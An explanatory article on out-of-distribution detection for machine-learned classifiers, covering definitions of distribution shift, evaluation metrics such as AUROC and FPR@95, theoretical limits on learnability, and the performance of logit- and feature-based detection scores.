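# Whether out-of-distribution detectors can be trusted when they are themselves machine-learned

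## What a learned detector does and how its performance is measured

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs that are unlike the model's training data. Such detectors exist because a trained model seldom indicates on its own that an input lies outside what it learned.

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no way to answer "neither" when shown an aeroplane. It computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so "cat" and "dog" share all the probability whatever the photograph contains. Softmax weights each class by the exponential of its logit. If the aeroplane produced logits of 6 for dog and 1 for cat (invented numbers), the classifier would call it a dog with 99.3% confidence, because e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) is about 0.993.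 The aeroplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which explains that this can happen whenever the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it resembles neither animal.

The same thing happens with inputs other than pet photographs. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) describes English-language phone assistants that respond to speech in another language with an English sentence, usually one unrelated to what the speaker said. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, had an average confidence of 91% in the digit it chose.

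Engineers worried about this problem long before deep learning, usually calling it novelty detection. In 1992, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* presented a classifier for a NASA diagnosis task that could reject kinds of faults absent from its training. In 1994, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed a numerical measure of how novel an input to a neural network is. Modern work starts with Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose baseline used only the probability of the network's top class. They tested it on images, text and speech.

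### Ordinary and unusual inputs

An in-distribution input, or ordinary input for short, comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution, or unusual, input comes from a different source. How odd the input looks does not matter, so a blurred photograph of a three-legged dog is ordinary if it belongs to the same collection as the training photographs. Li and colleagues use this point to distinguish out-of-distribution detection from anomaly and outlier detection, where it is correct to flag a rare member of the familiar population.

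The phrase "a different source" is still imprecise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, note that even the founding papers lack a formal definition, and they give one. Roughly, a second distribution is out-of-distribution if some region of the possible inputs holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the ordinary distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are out-of-distribution for a collection of animal pictures. This definition excludes any pair of sources that overlap substantially, and so excludes many real changes in data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead decide for each experiment what counts as unusual, because they argue that a fixed boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

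Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In semantic shift, the input shows a new kind of object, such as the aeroplane, and the classifier has no correct label to give. In covariate shift, the object is familiar but the conditions have changed, as with a dog in a cartoon or a chest X-ray from another hospital's machine. If x is the input and y is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution p(x) but not p(y|x), the relation of label to input. Definitions of semantic shift vary. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) held fixed, whereas *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines it as a change in the label distribution p(y), which also changes p(x). The second definition fits the aeroplane example better,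 because adding aeroplanes to a stream of photographs changes p(x). The two shifts often occur together. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that then receives pictures from a collection of scenes, where both the categories and the style of picture are new.

Specifications differ on whether a detector should raise an alarm at covariate shift. For Zhang and colleagues, a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good system should label it correctly without raising an alarm. Yang and colleagues agree for most image classification but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. An alarm on the same blurry picture is therefore an error under one specification and a success under the other, so whoever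 buys or builds a detector has to decide which specification applies before its performance figures mean much.

Researchers also grade unusual inputs as near or far by how closely they resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects (bottles, apples) as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. In an earlier version of the same benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets had only semantic shift (new classes), and far sets also had an obvious change of style. ImageNet has so many classes that resemblance gives no clear ordering, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet, then, "near" means "hard", so it is true by construction that detectors struggle with near inputs.

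### The score and the threshold

Nearly all detectors use a scoring function S, which assigns each input x a single number for how unusual it is, and a threshold λ, which the operator picks. The detector flags the input if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it through. Many papers, including *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), reverse the sign so that a high score means "ordinary". The two conventions are equivalent, and from here on a higher score means more unusual.

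Some detectors compute their scores from the classifier's outputs, for instance by treating low confidence in the top class as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. Others use the classifier's features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. Still others fit a separate model of the data's density, or how probable each input is under the training distribution. A detector that uses the outputs or internal activations of an already trained network, without retraining it, is called post-hoc. Krumpl and colleagues explain that post-hoc detectors are appealing because the operator doesn't have to retrain the classifier and keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

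The threshold is a separate decision that depends on how many alarms the system's operators can handle. If it is badly placed, even a detector with an excellent score will still miss the aeroplane or raise more false alarms over pictures of cats than the operators can check.

### Why it matters that the detector is learned

A learned detector is a scoring rule fitted to data. Engineers design a smoke alarm to respond to a known target, smoke, but developers usually fit a learned detector to ordinary inputs alone, because nobody can list in advance what will turn up in use. The data therefore show what is normal, but not which departures from normal the score should respond to. Developers can add examples of unusual inputs, but Shafaei and colleagues note that the same problem remains for any outlier those examples don't represent.

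A post-hoc detector also depends on the network it monitors. Training favours information that helps the network separate the training classes, so other information may be lost before it reaches the detector. Anthony and colleagues found an odd consequence in a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish. They tested detectors on photographs in which someone had marked the skin with ink, which never occurred in the training images. The Mahalanobis score, a common feature-based detector, had an AUROC (a measure of detection explained below) 31.5% higher on red ink than on black, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesions. The group then recoloured other artefacts in the photographs, to rule out an accident of the dataset, and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Most did significantly worse when the foreign object did not share the colour of what the classifier had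 learned to recognise. The classifier's features cannot fully explain this, because a separate density model that uses nothing from the classifier also did worse on the dissimilar colours. The result also fits poorly with the near-and-far scheme, since the more similar artefact was easier to detect.

A learned detector must also extrapolate. Its score on an unfamiliar input comes from a fitted function in a region where it had no training data, and good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee good performance there. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this problem affects an important class of networks, those built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions,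 and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it moves outward along a straight line and eventually stays in one region. There each logit changes at its own constant rate, the gap between the largest and the others grows without limit, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. A detector that relies on the network's confidence will therefore score some inputs extremely far from the training data as the most ordinary.

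The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be moved outward indefinitely. Hein and colleagues report, however, that the idea still helps to produce meaningless images that a network classifies with high confidence. They also prove that another type of network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training points, gives nearly equal probabilities far from the data. A detector's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the shape of the function its designers chose, and it cannot be determined from the ordinary data alone.

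### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure, as Hendrycks and Gimpel warn, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if 99% of inputs are ordinary. Two error rates measure performance better. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of unusual inputs that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate, though one of them may stay the same.

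A small example makes the trade visible. Let three ordinary inputs have scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unusual inputs 0.4 and 0.9.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1/2 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes all the rows in one number, the chance that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Computing it by hand means comparing each of the two unusual inputs with each of the three ordinary ones, which makes six pairs. The unusual input at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary inputs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.1 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6. That is five wins out of six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *In or Out?* (2023) describes the convention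 of counting a tie as half a win.

This calculation uses no threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change the result. The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number, which uses every threshold. Lowering the threshold from top to bottom and plotting the share of unusual inputs caught against the false-alarm rate gives a curve. The curve has height 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the remaining two thirds, so the area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6.

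AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so a network can be very confident about unusual inputs and still support a decent detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the confidence score of the digit classifier that gave random noise 91% confidence, since real digits mostly received higher confidence still. By contrast, the ranking was poor when Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

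An operator has to run the detector at one threshold, but AUROC averages over many thresholds that no one would use. FPR@95 is the miss rate at the single threshold that lets 95% of ordinary inputs through, so lower is better. It can be poor even when the same detector's AUROC looks good. The example has only three ordinary inputs, so letting at least 95% through means letting all three through. The threshold must therefore lie above 0.6, and the detector misses half of the unusual inputs. Its FPR@95 is 50%, although its AUROC is 0.83. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested scores based on classifier outputs across 14 models and found an average FPR@95 above 60%, so most of the unusual images passed as ordinary.

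FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers disagree about which class is positive, so published figures are easy to misread. If ordinary inputs are positive, a false positive is an unusual input that the detector misses, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues call the unusual inputs positive, which makes FPR@95 the false-alarm rate when the threshold catches 95% of unusual inputs. In the example, the threshold would have to drop to 0.4 to catch both unusual inputs. One ordinary input in three would then set off the alarm, so the detector's FPR@95 would be 33% instead of 50%. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports this second quantity as FNR@95. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies that refer to one another switch between the two definitions without notice.

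This confusion doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the number unchanged. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unusual inputs are. Another measure, AUPR, takes rarity into account by plotting precision (the share of the detector's "positive" verdicts that are correct) against the share of positives found, but it does depend on which class is called positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of film reviews on a mixture in which about 11% of the texts were reviews of other products. The AUROC was 0.95. The AUPR was 0.99 with the film reviews as the positive class, but 0.60 with the product reviews, which a detector is meant to catch.

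## What must be assumed before any detector can work

A detector trained only on ordinary inputs has to rank kinds of input that its designer has never seen, and no amount of ordinary data can determine that ranking.

Suppose each ordinary input is a single number drawn from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Unusual inputs come from either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), the same curve shifted two units to the right or left. The designer knows the ordinary curve exactly but does not know which of the other two will occur.

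Suppose the designer uses x itself as the score. The AUROC is then the chance that an unusual input U exceeds an ordinary input O. If U comes from the right-hand curve, the difference U − O follows a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so

P(U > O) = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from N(0,1) falls below z. If U comes from the left-hand curve, the mean is −2 and the AUROC drops to 0.079, far worse than guessing.

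A more cautious designer would score by distance from zero, |x|. An unusual input U then scores higher than an ordinary input O when U² − O² = (U − O)(U + O) is positive. If U comes from the right-hand curve, both factors have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because U and O are independent draws from bell curves with equal variance. Each factor is therefore positive with probability 0.9214. The product is positive when the factors share a sign, so the AUROC is 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855. By symmetry, the left-hand curve gives the same figure.

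| Unusual data | Score: x | Score: −x | Score: distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.855 |
| N(−2,1) | 0.079 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| N(0,1) with minus signs removed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the unusual data follow one known distribution, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, the density of the unusual data at x divided by the density of the ordinary data at x. For the right-hand curve this ratio is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so no score does better than x itself. For the left-hand curve, no score does better than −x. If the two curves are equally likely, the ratio rises with |x|, and no score can average more than 0.855 over the two cases. The best score depends on the unseen data and can't be determined from the ordinary data, which are the same in both cases.

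In the last row of the table, removing the minus signs changes the distribution but leaves every distance from zero the same, so the cautious score does no better than guessing. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that this can happen whenever different inputs can share a score, because moving probability among those inputs can produce a new distribution with exactly the same scores as the ordinary one. This holds even if the detector's designer knows the ordinary distribution perfectly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that several different distributions can produce the same scores. In the example, making every sign negative gives the same scores as making every sign positive.

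*GradPCA* (2025) states a similar theorem for detectors that give only a yes or no: for any such detector and any ordinary distribution, some unusual distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. This is because unusual inputs can all lie inside the region the detector accepts, unless it accepts nothing, in which case it is useless.

These proofs show that the claim "detects unusual inputs" is incomplete unless it specifies which unusual inputs. They build the unusual distribution around inputs the detector misses, so they don't establish that such a distribution will occur in use. They also leave open whether a detector could succeed against every distribution in some reasonable, limited set.

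### Whether detection is learnable

Supervised learning theory guarantees that if a family of classifiers isn't too flexible, then with enough labelled examples an algorithm's error approaches the lowest error available in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, examines whether detection has a comparable guarantee when the algorithm is trained only on ordinary data.

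Let h be a rule that accepts or flags each input, and let α be the share of unusual inputs in use. Write R_in(h) for the rule's false-alarm rate and R_out(h) for its miss rate. (In the full setting the rule must also label the ordinary inputs correctly.) The overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Now fix a family of rules H and a set 𝒟 of pairs, each made of an ordinary and an unusual distribution. Detection is learnable in 𝒟 if some algorithm A, given n ordinary examples T, satisfies

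E[R_α(A(T))] − inf R_α(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0,

for every pair in 𝒟 and every α. Here E averages over the random examples, and inf is the lowest error that any rule in H can reach. The definition doesn't demand zero error. It demands that the algorithm get close to the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

Overlapping distributions break this guarantee. With N(0,1) as the ordinary data and N(2,1) as the unusual data, the rule with the lowest overall error flags x when

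x > 1 + ½ ln((1 − α)/α).

If half of all inputs are unusual, the cut-off is 1. If one in a hundred is unusual, it is about 3.3, and the "best" rule misses 90% of the unusual inputs because catching more would cause too many false alarms. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which cut-off to use. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if a family of rules can come arbitrarily close to its lowest false-alarm rate and its lowest miss rate with the same rule. When normal and unusual inputs overlap, no family that can both accept everything and flag everything meets this condition. So no useful family makes detection learnable when 𝒟 contains every possible pair.

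Detection can be unlearnable even when the goal is only a good ranking, as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under AUROC only if the best AUROC against a mixture of two unusual distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The two-sided example fails this condition because the average is 0.921 and the best AUROC against the mixture is only 0.855.

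Overlap may be unrealistic, since nobody expects a picture of a house number to turn up in a collection of animals and vehicles, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out. Fang and colleagues therefore turn to pairs with disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. They measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning, but for detection with disjoint supports it guarantees failure under two mild conditions: every input is flagged by at least one rule in the family, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Detection fails because the set 𝒟 contains boundaries of every shape, and a family of limited flexibility can't match them all.

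Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which learning succeeds:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** For fully connected ReLU networks of suitable size, and for detectors that apply a threshold to common scores from such networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible values. The theorem gives little comfort if learning means getting to know them one by one.
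- **A compatible rule.** If only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each ordinary distribution has one rule that is nearly best on the ordinary data and on every unusual distribution that may accompany it. This fits the way researchers work, with a handful of training sets, but nobody can check the condition without knowing the unusual distributions.
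- **Even coverage.** Detection is also learnable if a perfect rule exists in a family of limited flexibility and the ordinary and unusual data together cover a fixed region fairly evenly. Any part of the region without ordinary data must then belong to the unusual data. This is demanding, because a new kind of input may fill only a small corner of what the ordinary data leave empty.

They conclude that no algorithm should be expected to work universally. Far detection, where a fixed gap separates the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, is learnable under suitable conditions, and a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples can do it. They leave a theory of near detection as an open question.

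### Which assumptions are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more favourable results by separating two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if one can state in advance how many ordinary examples will be enough for every pair in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops and returns a rule with the promised accuracy, but the number of examples depends on the unknown distribution and has no overall limit. An operator with a non-uniform guarantee still gets a good detector but can't know in advance how much data it will need.

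The central algorithm checks each input against every pair of distributions that the assumptions allow and that could have produced the training examples. If any of those pairs could produce the input as an unusual one, the algorithm flags it; otherwise, it accepts it. The true pair is always among those checked, so the detector never misses an unusual input, and its only errors are false alarms. Stronger assumptions rule out some pairs, so the detector can accept more inputs.

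| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary support has a known size limit |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for either the ordinary or the unusual data | Yes | Yes, with the same size limit |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ordinary support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
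| Disjoint supports, convex ordinary support, and ordinary data with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a size limit |

The first row is the most surprising, because a perfect rule exists for every pair with disjoint supports. But the unusual data may all sit at one point. Suppose the ordinary examples look evenly spread between 0 and 1. They might come from the whole interval, or from all of it except a tiny gap at 0.37 that contains every unusual input. If the gap is small enough, a detector cannot tell the two cases apart from a finite sample. To be safe it must flag 0.37, but the same argument applies to every other point in the interval, so it would flag almost everything. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for any algorithm, some pair forces an expected error of at least α(1 − α). With 10% unusual inputs, that is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a detector that never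 raises an alarm.

The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a compatible rule and a family that is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense would be enough. The counterexample uses a family with a VC dimension of only 1. This result is consistent with the observation by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that a perfect density model would detect perfectly when supports are disjoint. A perfect model would include the gap at 0.37, but a finite sample doesn't reveal it.

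Knowing that the supports are a distance τ apart solves the problem. Every input within τ of a training example must then be ordinary, so the detector accepts a ball of radius τ around each example and flags the rest. We can bound the number of examples this takes by dividing the ordinary support into cubes small enough that one training example makes the detector accept its whole cube. If the support has diameter at most R in n dimensions, fewer than M = (2√n R/τ)^n cubes are needed. After N examples, the chance that the false-alarm rate still exceeds ε is at most M e^(−εN/M).

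With R = 10τ in two dimensions, M is 800, and about 155,000 examples ensure a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions, M is about 10^18. This is an upper bound, and real data may occupy very few of the cubes, but the positive result doesn't show that a training set of practical size is enough.

Assuming a smooth density works for a similar reason. If the density of the unusual data can't change abruptly and is zero wherever ordinary data occur, it must be small nearby, so small balls around the training examples contain few unusual inputs. If the density of the ordinary data is the smooth one, the detector can instead accept regions where that density is clearly above zero. Both versions allow the two supports to touch, so they partly answer the open question about near detection, but the designer must still know in advance how smooth the density is.

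If the set of ordinary inputs is convex, any point between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary, so the detector can accept everything inside the tightest convex shape around its training examples. In one dimension this shape is the interval from the smallest to the largest example, and the method works. In two dimensions it fails if nearly all the ordinary data lie exactly on a circle, because a polygon with its corners on the circle meets the circle only at those corners. Requiring the ordinary data to have a density rules out this case, since a boundary has no area. But the data can still concentrate arbitrarily close to the edge, so the number of examples needed has no upper limit.

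### The no-free-lunch theorem

Several entries in the right-hand column follow from Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, uniform learning is impossible for any set of pairs in which arbitrarily large groups of points can be split between ordinary and unusual in every possible way, and in which probability can move freely within each support.

The proof is a counting argument. Give the algorithm a budget of N examples, take 3N points, and choose 2N of them at random to be ordinary, each equally likely to occur. The other N are unusual. The algorithm sees at most N different ordinary points, so at least half the ordinary probability lies on points it hasn't seen, mixed at random with all the unusual ones. It can only guess about these. Accepting them all costs an error of α, and flagging them all costs at least (1 − α)/2, so some pair forces an expected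 error of at least

min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

With 10% unusual inputs, the error floor is 0.10, the same as the error of a detector that never raises an alarm. A larger budget doesn't help, because the opponent can take more points. A fixed gap between supports doesn't help either if the ordinary data can spread without limit, because there is always room for more well-separated points, so uniform learning in the table needs a size limit as well as a gap.

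The theorem no longer applies when the designer can restrict the shape of the ordinary region. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, treat detection as learning from positive examples only, and assume that the true ordinary region belongs to a known family of shapes. The rule they study, much like Garov and Chaudhuri's, accepts an input only if every shape in the family that contains all the training examples also contains that input. This rule never misses an unusual input. Researchers have long known that it also achieves a low false-alarm rate if the family of all intersections of these shapes has a finite VC dimension.

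Boxes with sides parallel to the axes satisfy the condition, because the intersection of two boxes is another box (or empty). The rule then accepts any input inside the smallest box that contains all the training examples. A standard calculation shows that in ten dimensions about 2,400 examples give a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, compared with the 10^18 cubes above. So few examples are enough only because we assume the true region is a box. If it is actually a ring, the box also accepts unusual inputs in the hole in the middle.

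The new results concern learners that must return a rule from the original family, as a detector with a fixed architecture must, even though the safe rule may lie outside it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is not enough for such learners, even for non-uniform learning. For any training sample, the family must also contain a limited list of rules that fit the sample, such that a rule chosen at random from the list rarely accepts any particular wrong input. A rule that accepts everything fits ordinary data perfectly, so fitting the training data is not enough here, whereas in supervised learning any rule in a learnable family that fits the training data will do, given enough data.

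### From the theorems to real detectors

The impossibility theorems are about worst cases, in which the pair of distributions is chosen to hurt the algorithm most. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the change in its data isn't chosen that way, and Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that an analysis of average cases would give better results. They also think it plausible that existing detectors succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between supports. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they support it with theorems rather than measurements of real datasets, and they concede that the theory doesn't yet explain the practical success.

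Li and colleagues cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's categories, as one example of a gap. The compilers of ImageNet-O chose images that a standard classifier confidently mistook for ImageNet categories, so that classifier's confidence does not separate the two collections. A gap helps a detector only if it is present in the quantity the detector measures, and the gap between cats and dogs was absent in a network that never had to tell them apart. This is partly why Li and colleagues hold that detectors built on classifiers answer the wrong question.

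The method for far detection requires the designer to choose τ, which ordinary data can't reveal because it depends on where the unusual data lie. If τ is too high, the accepted balls reach into the unusual region, and the detector is no longer guaranteed to catch every unusual input. If it is too low, the detector needs more examples to avoid false alarms. Example outliers can show that a proposed τ is too high, but they can't show that it is low enough for kinds of input that nobody collected.

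An operator may learn more by watching the inputs that arrive in use. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying detectors that receive a whole batch of unlabelled inputs, which could, for example, help to estimate α. However, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two situations that produce the same stream of unlabelled inputs but differ in which inputs are unusual. Any method that sets its threshold without labels must behave the same way in both, so it needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

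## Scores read from a trained classifier

Since ordinary data can't be used to identify the best score, every post-hoc detector relies on a guess about how a trained classifier reacts to something new. One guess is that the classifier will be unsure of its answer, and another is that the input's features will lie far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that both guesses fail in common situations and that refining the scores won't fix this.

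In the formulas below, the classifier has K classes. For an input x, it computes a list of features z, logits f₁ to f_K, and softmax probabilities p₁ to p_K.

### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, with its sign reversed so that high means unusual:

S(x) = −max p_k.

Hendrycks and Gimpel supported maximum softmax probability (MSP) with experiments, which showed that classifiers tend to be more confident about inputs they classify correctly than about unusual inputs or inputs they get wrong. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, MSP separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and ordinary photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Using one score for both tasks may be convenient, but a detector of unusual inputs will then also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.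 Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of one image network and found MSP highly sensitive to whether the classifier was right. MSP also did worse when the unusual data resembled the ordinary data. For a part-of-speech tagger that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on newspaper text, MSP detected tweets with an AUROC of 0.80 but blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

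MSP has a further problem when there are many similar classes. ImageNet has several classes that look much alike, and a classifier may divide its probability among them. As Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out, an ordinary photograph can then get low confidence just because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the largest logit instead:

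S(x) = −max f_k.

This raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for a classifier of 365 kinds of place. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, it made almost no difference (0.901 versus 0.902).

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_k / T).

T is a constant, usually 1. The sum is dominated by the largest logit, so the energy is close to the negative of the largest logit and never differs from it by more than log K when T = 1. The connection to MSP is exact:

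log max p_k = max f_k + E(x).

MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on an ordinary photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into huskies, malamutes (a similar breed) and trucks. It receives a picture of a husky and one of an aeroplane, which belongs to none of these classes. The logits in this example are invented.

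| Input | Logits: husky, malamute, truck | Top probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 10, 9.5, 0 | 0.62 | 10 | −10.47 |
| Aeroplane | 0, 0, 4 | 0.96 | 4 | −4.04 |

MSP ranks the husky as more unusual, because the classifier splits most of its probability between two breeds. The largest logit and the energy both rank the aeroplane as more unusual. But if the aeroplane's logits had been 11, 11 and 11, its top probability would have been 0.33 and its energy −12.10, so MSP would have ranked the two images correctly and the energy would not. Which score is better depends on how unusual inputs affect the logits, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

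Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for energy, which is that it is aligned with the density of the inputs. If one defines a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), then low energy does mean high density. But ordinary training doesn't fit that density to the data. The training loss for an input with label y is

−log p_y = −f_y − E(x),

and adding any number c to all K logits leaves this loss unchanged while lowering the energy by c. Minimizing the loss therefore can't fix the energy of any input. What one can show is weaker. A small training step of size η, applied directly to the logits, changes the energy by η(Σ p_k² − p_y), which is zero or negative once the correct class has the highest probability. So training tends to lower the energy of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right, but this doesn't determine what happens to the energy of anything else.

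Still, the score often works. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR@95 over six out-of-distribution datasets from 51% to 33%. On pictures of textures, however, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

### Scores from the features

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score. The designer averages the training features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class centres. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, adjusted for that spread:

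S(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The adjustment divides the squared deviation in each independent direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose ordinary features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in a second. An input 10 units from the centre in the first direction scores 10²/100 = 1, while an input 3 units from the centre in the second direction scores 3²/1 = 9. The second input is therefore more unusual by Mahalanobis distance, even though it is closer to the centre by plain distance.

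If the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class, then a higher score always means a lower density under the nearest class. Under the same assumption, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities that are a softmax over linear functions of the features. The assumption is therefore natural for a softmax classifier, though training does not guarantee that the features satisfy it.

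Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't need bell curves, an advantage that *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) notes. The designer stores the training features and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest of them:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

This method is related to the one that provably works for far detection when a known gap separates ordinary and unusual inputs, but here the gap must exist among the classifier's features.

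Hybrids use features and logits together. The best known is ViM, short for virtual-logit matching. It finds the directions in which the training features mostly vary, takes the part r(x) of a new input's features that lies outside those directions, and treats the scaled length of r(x) as the logit of an extra class. The score is that extra class's softmax probability, which ranks inputs in the same order as

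S(x) = a‖r(x)‖ + E(x),

where a is a scaling constant. An input can therefore look unusual because its features point somewhere new, because its logits are low, or both.

### How well the scores work

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested these scores on networks trained on ImageNet. The AUROCs below are for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50), averaged over two near and three far datasets.

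| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Largest logit | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

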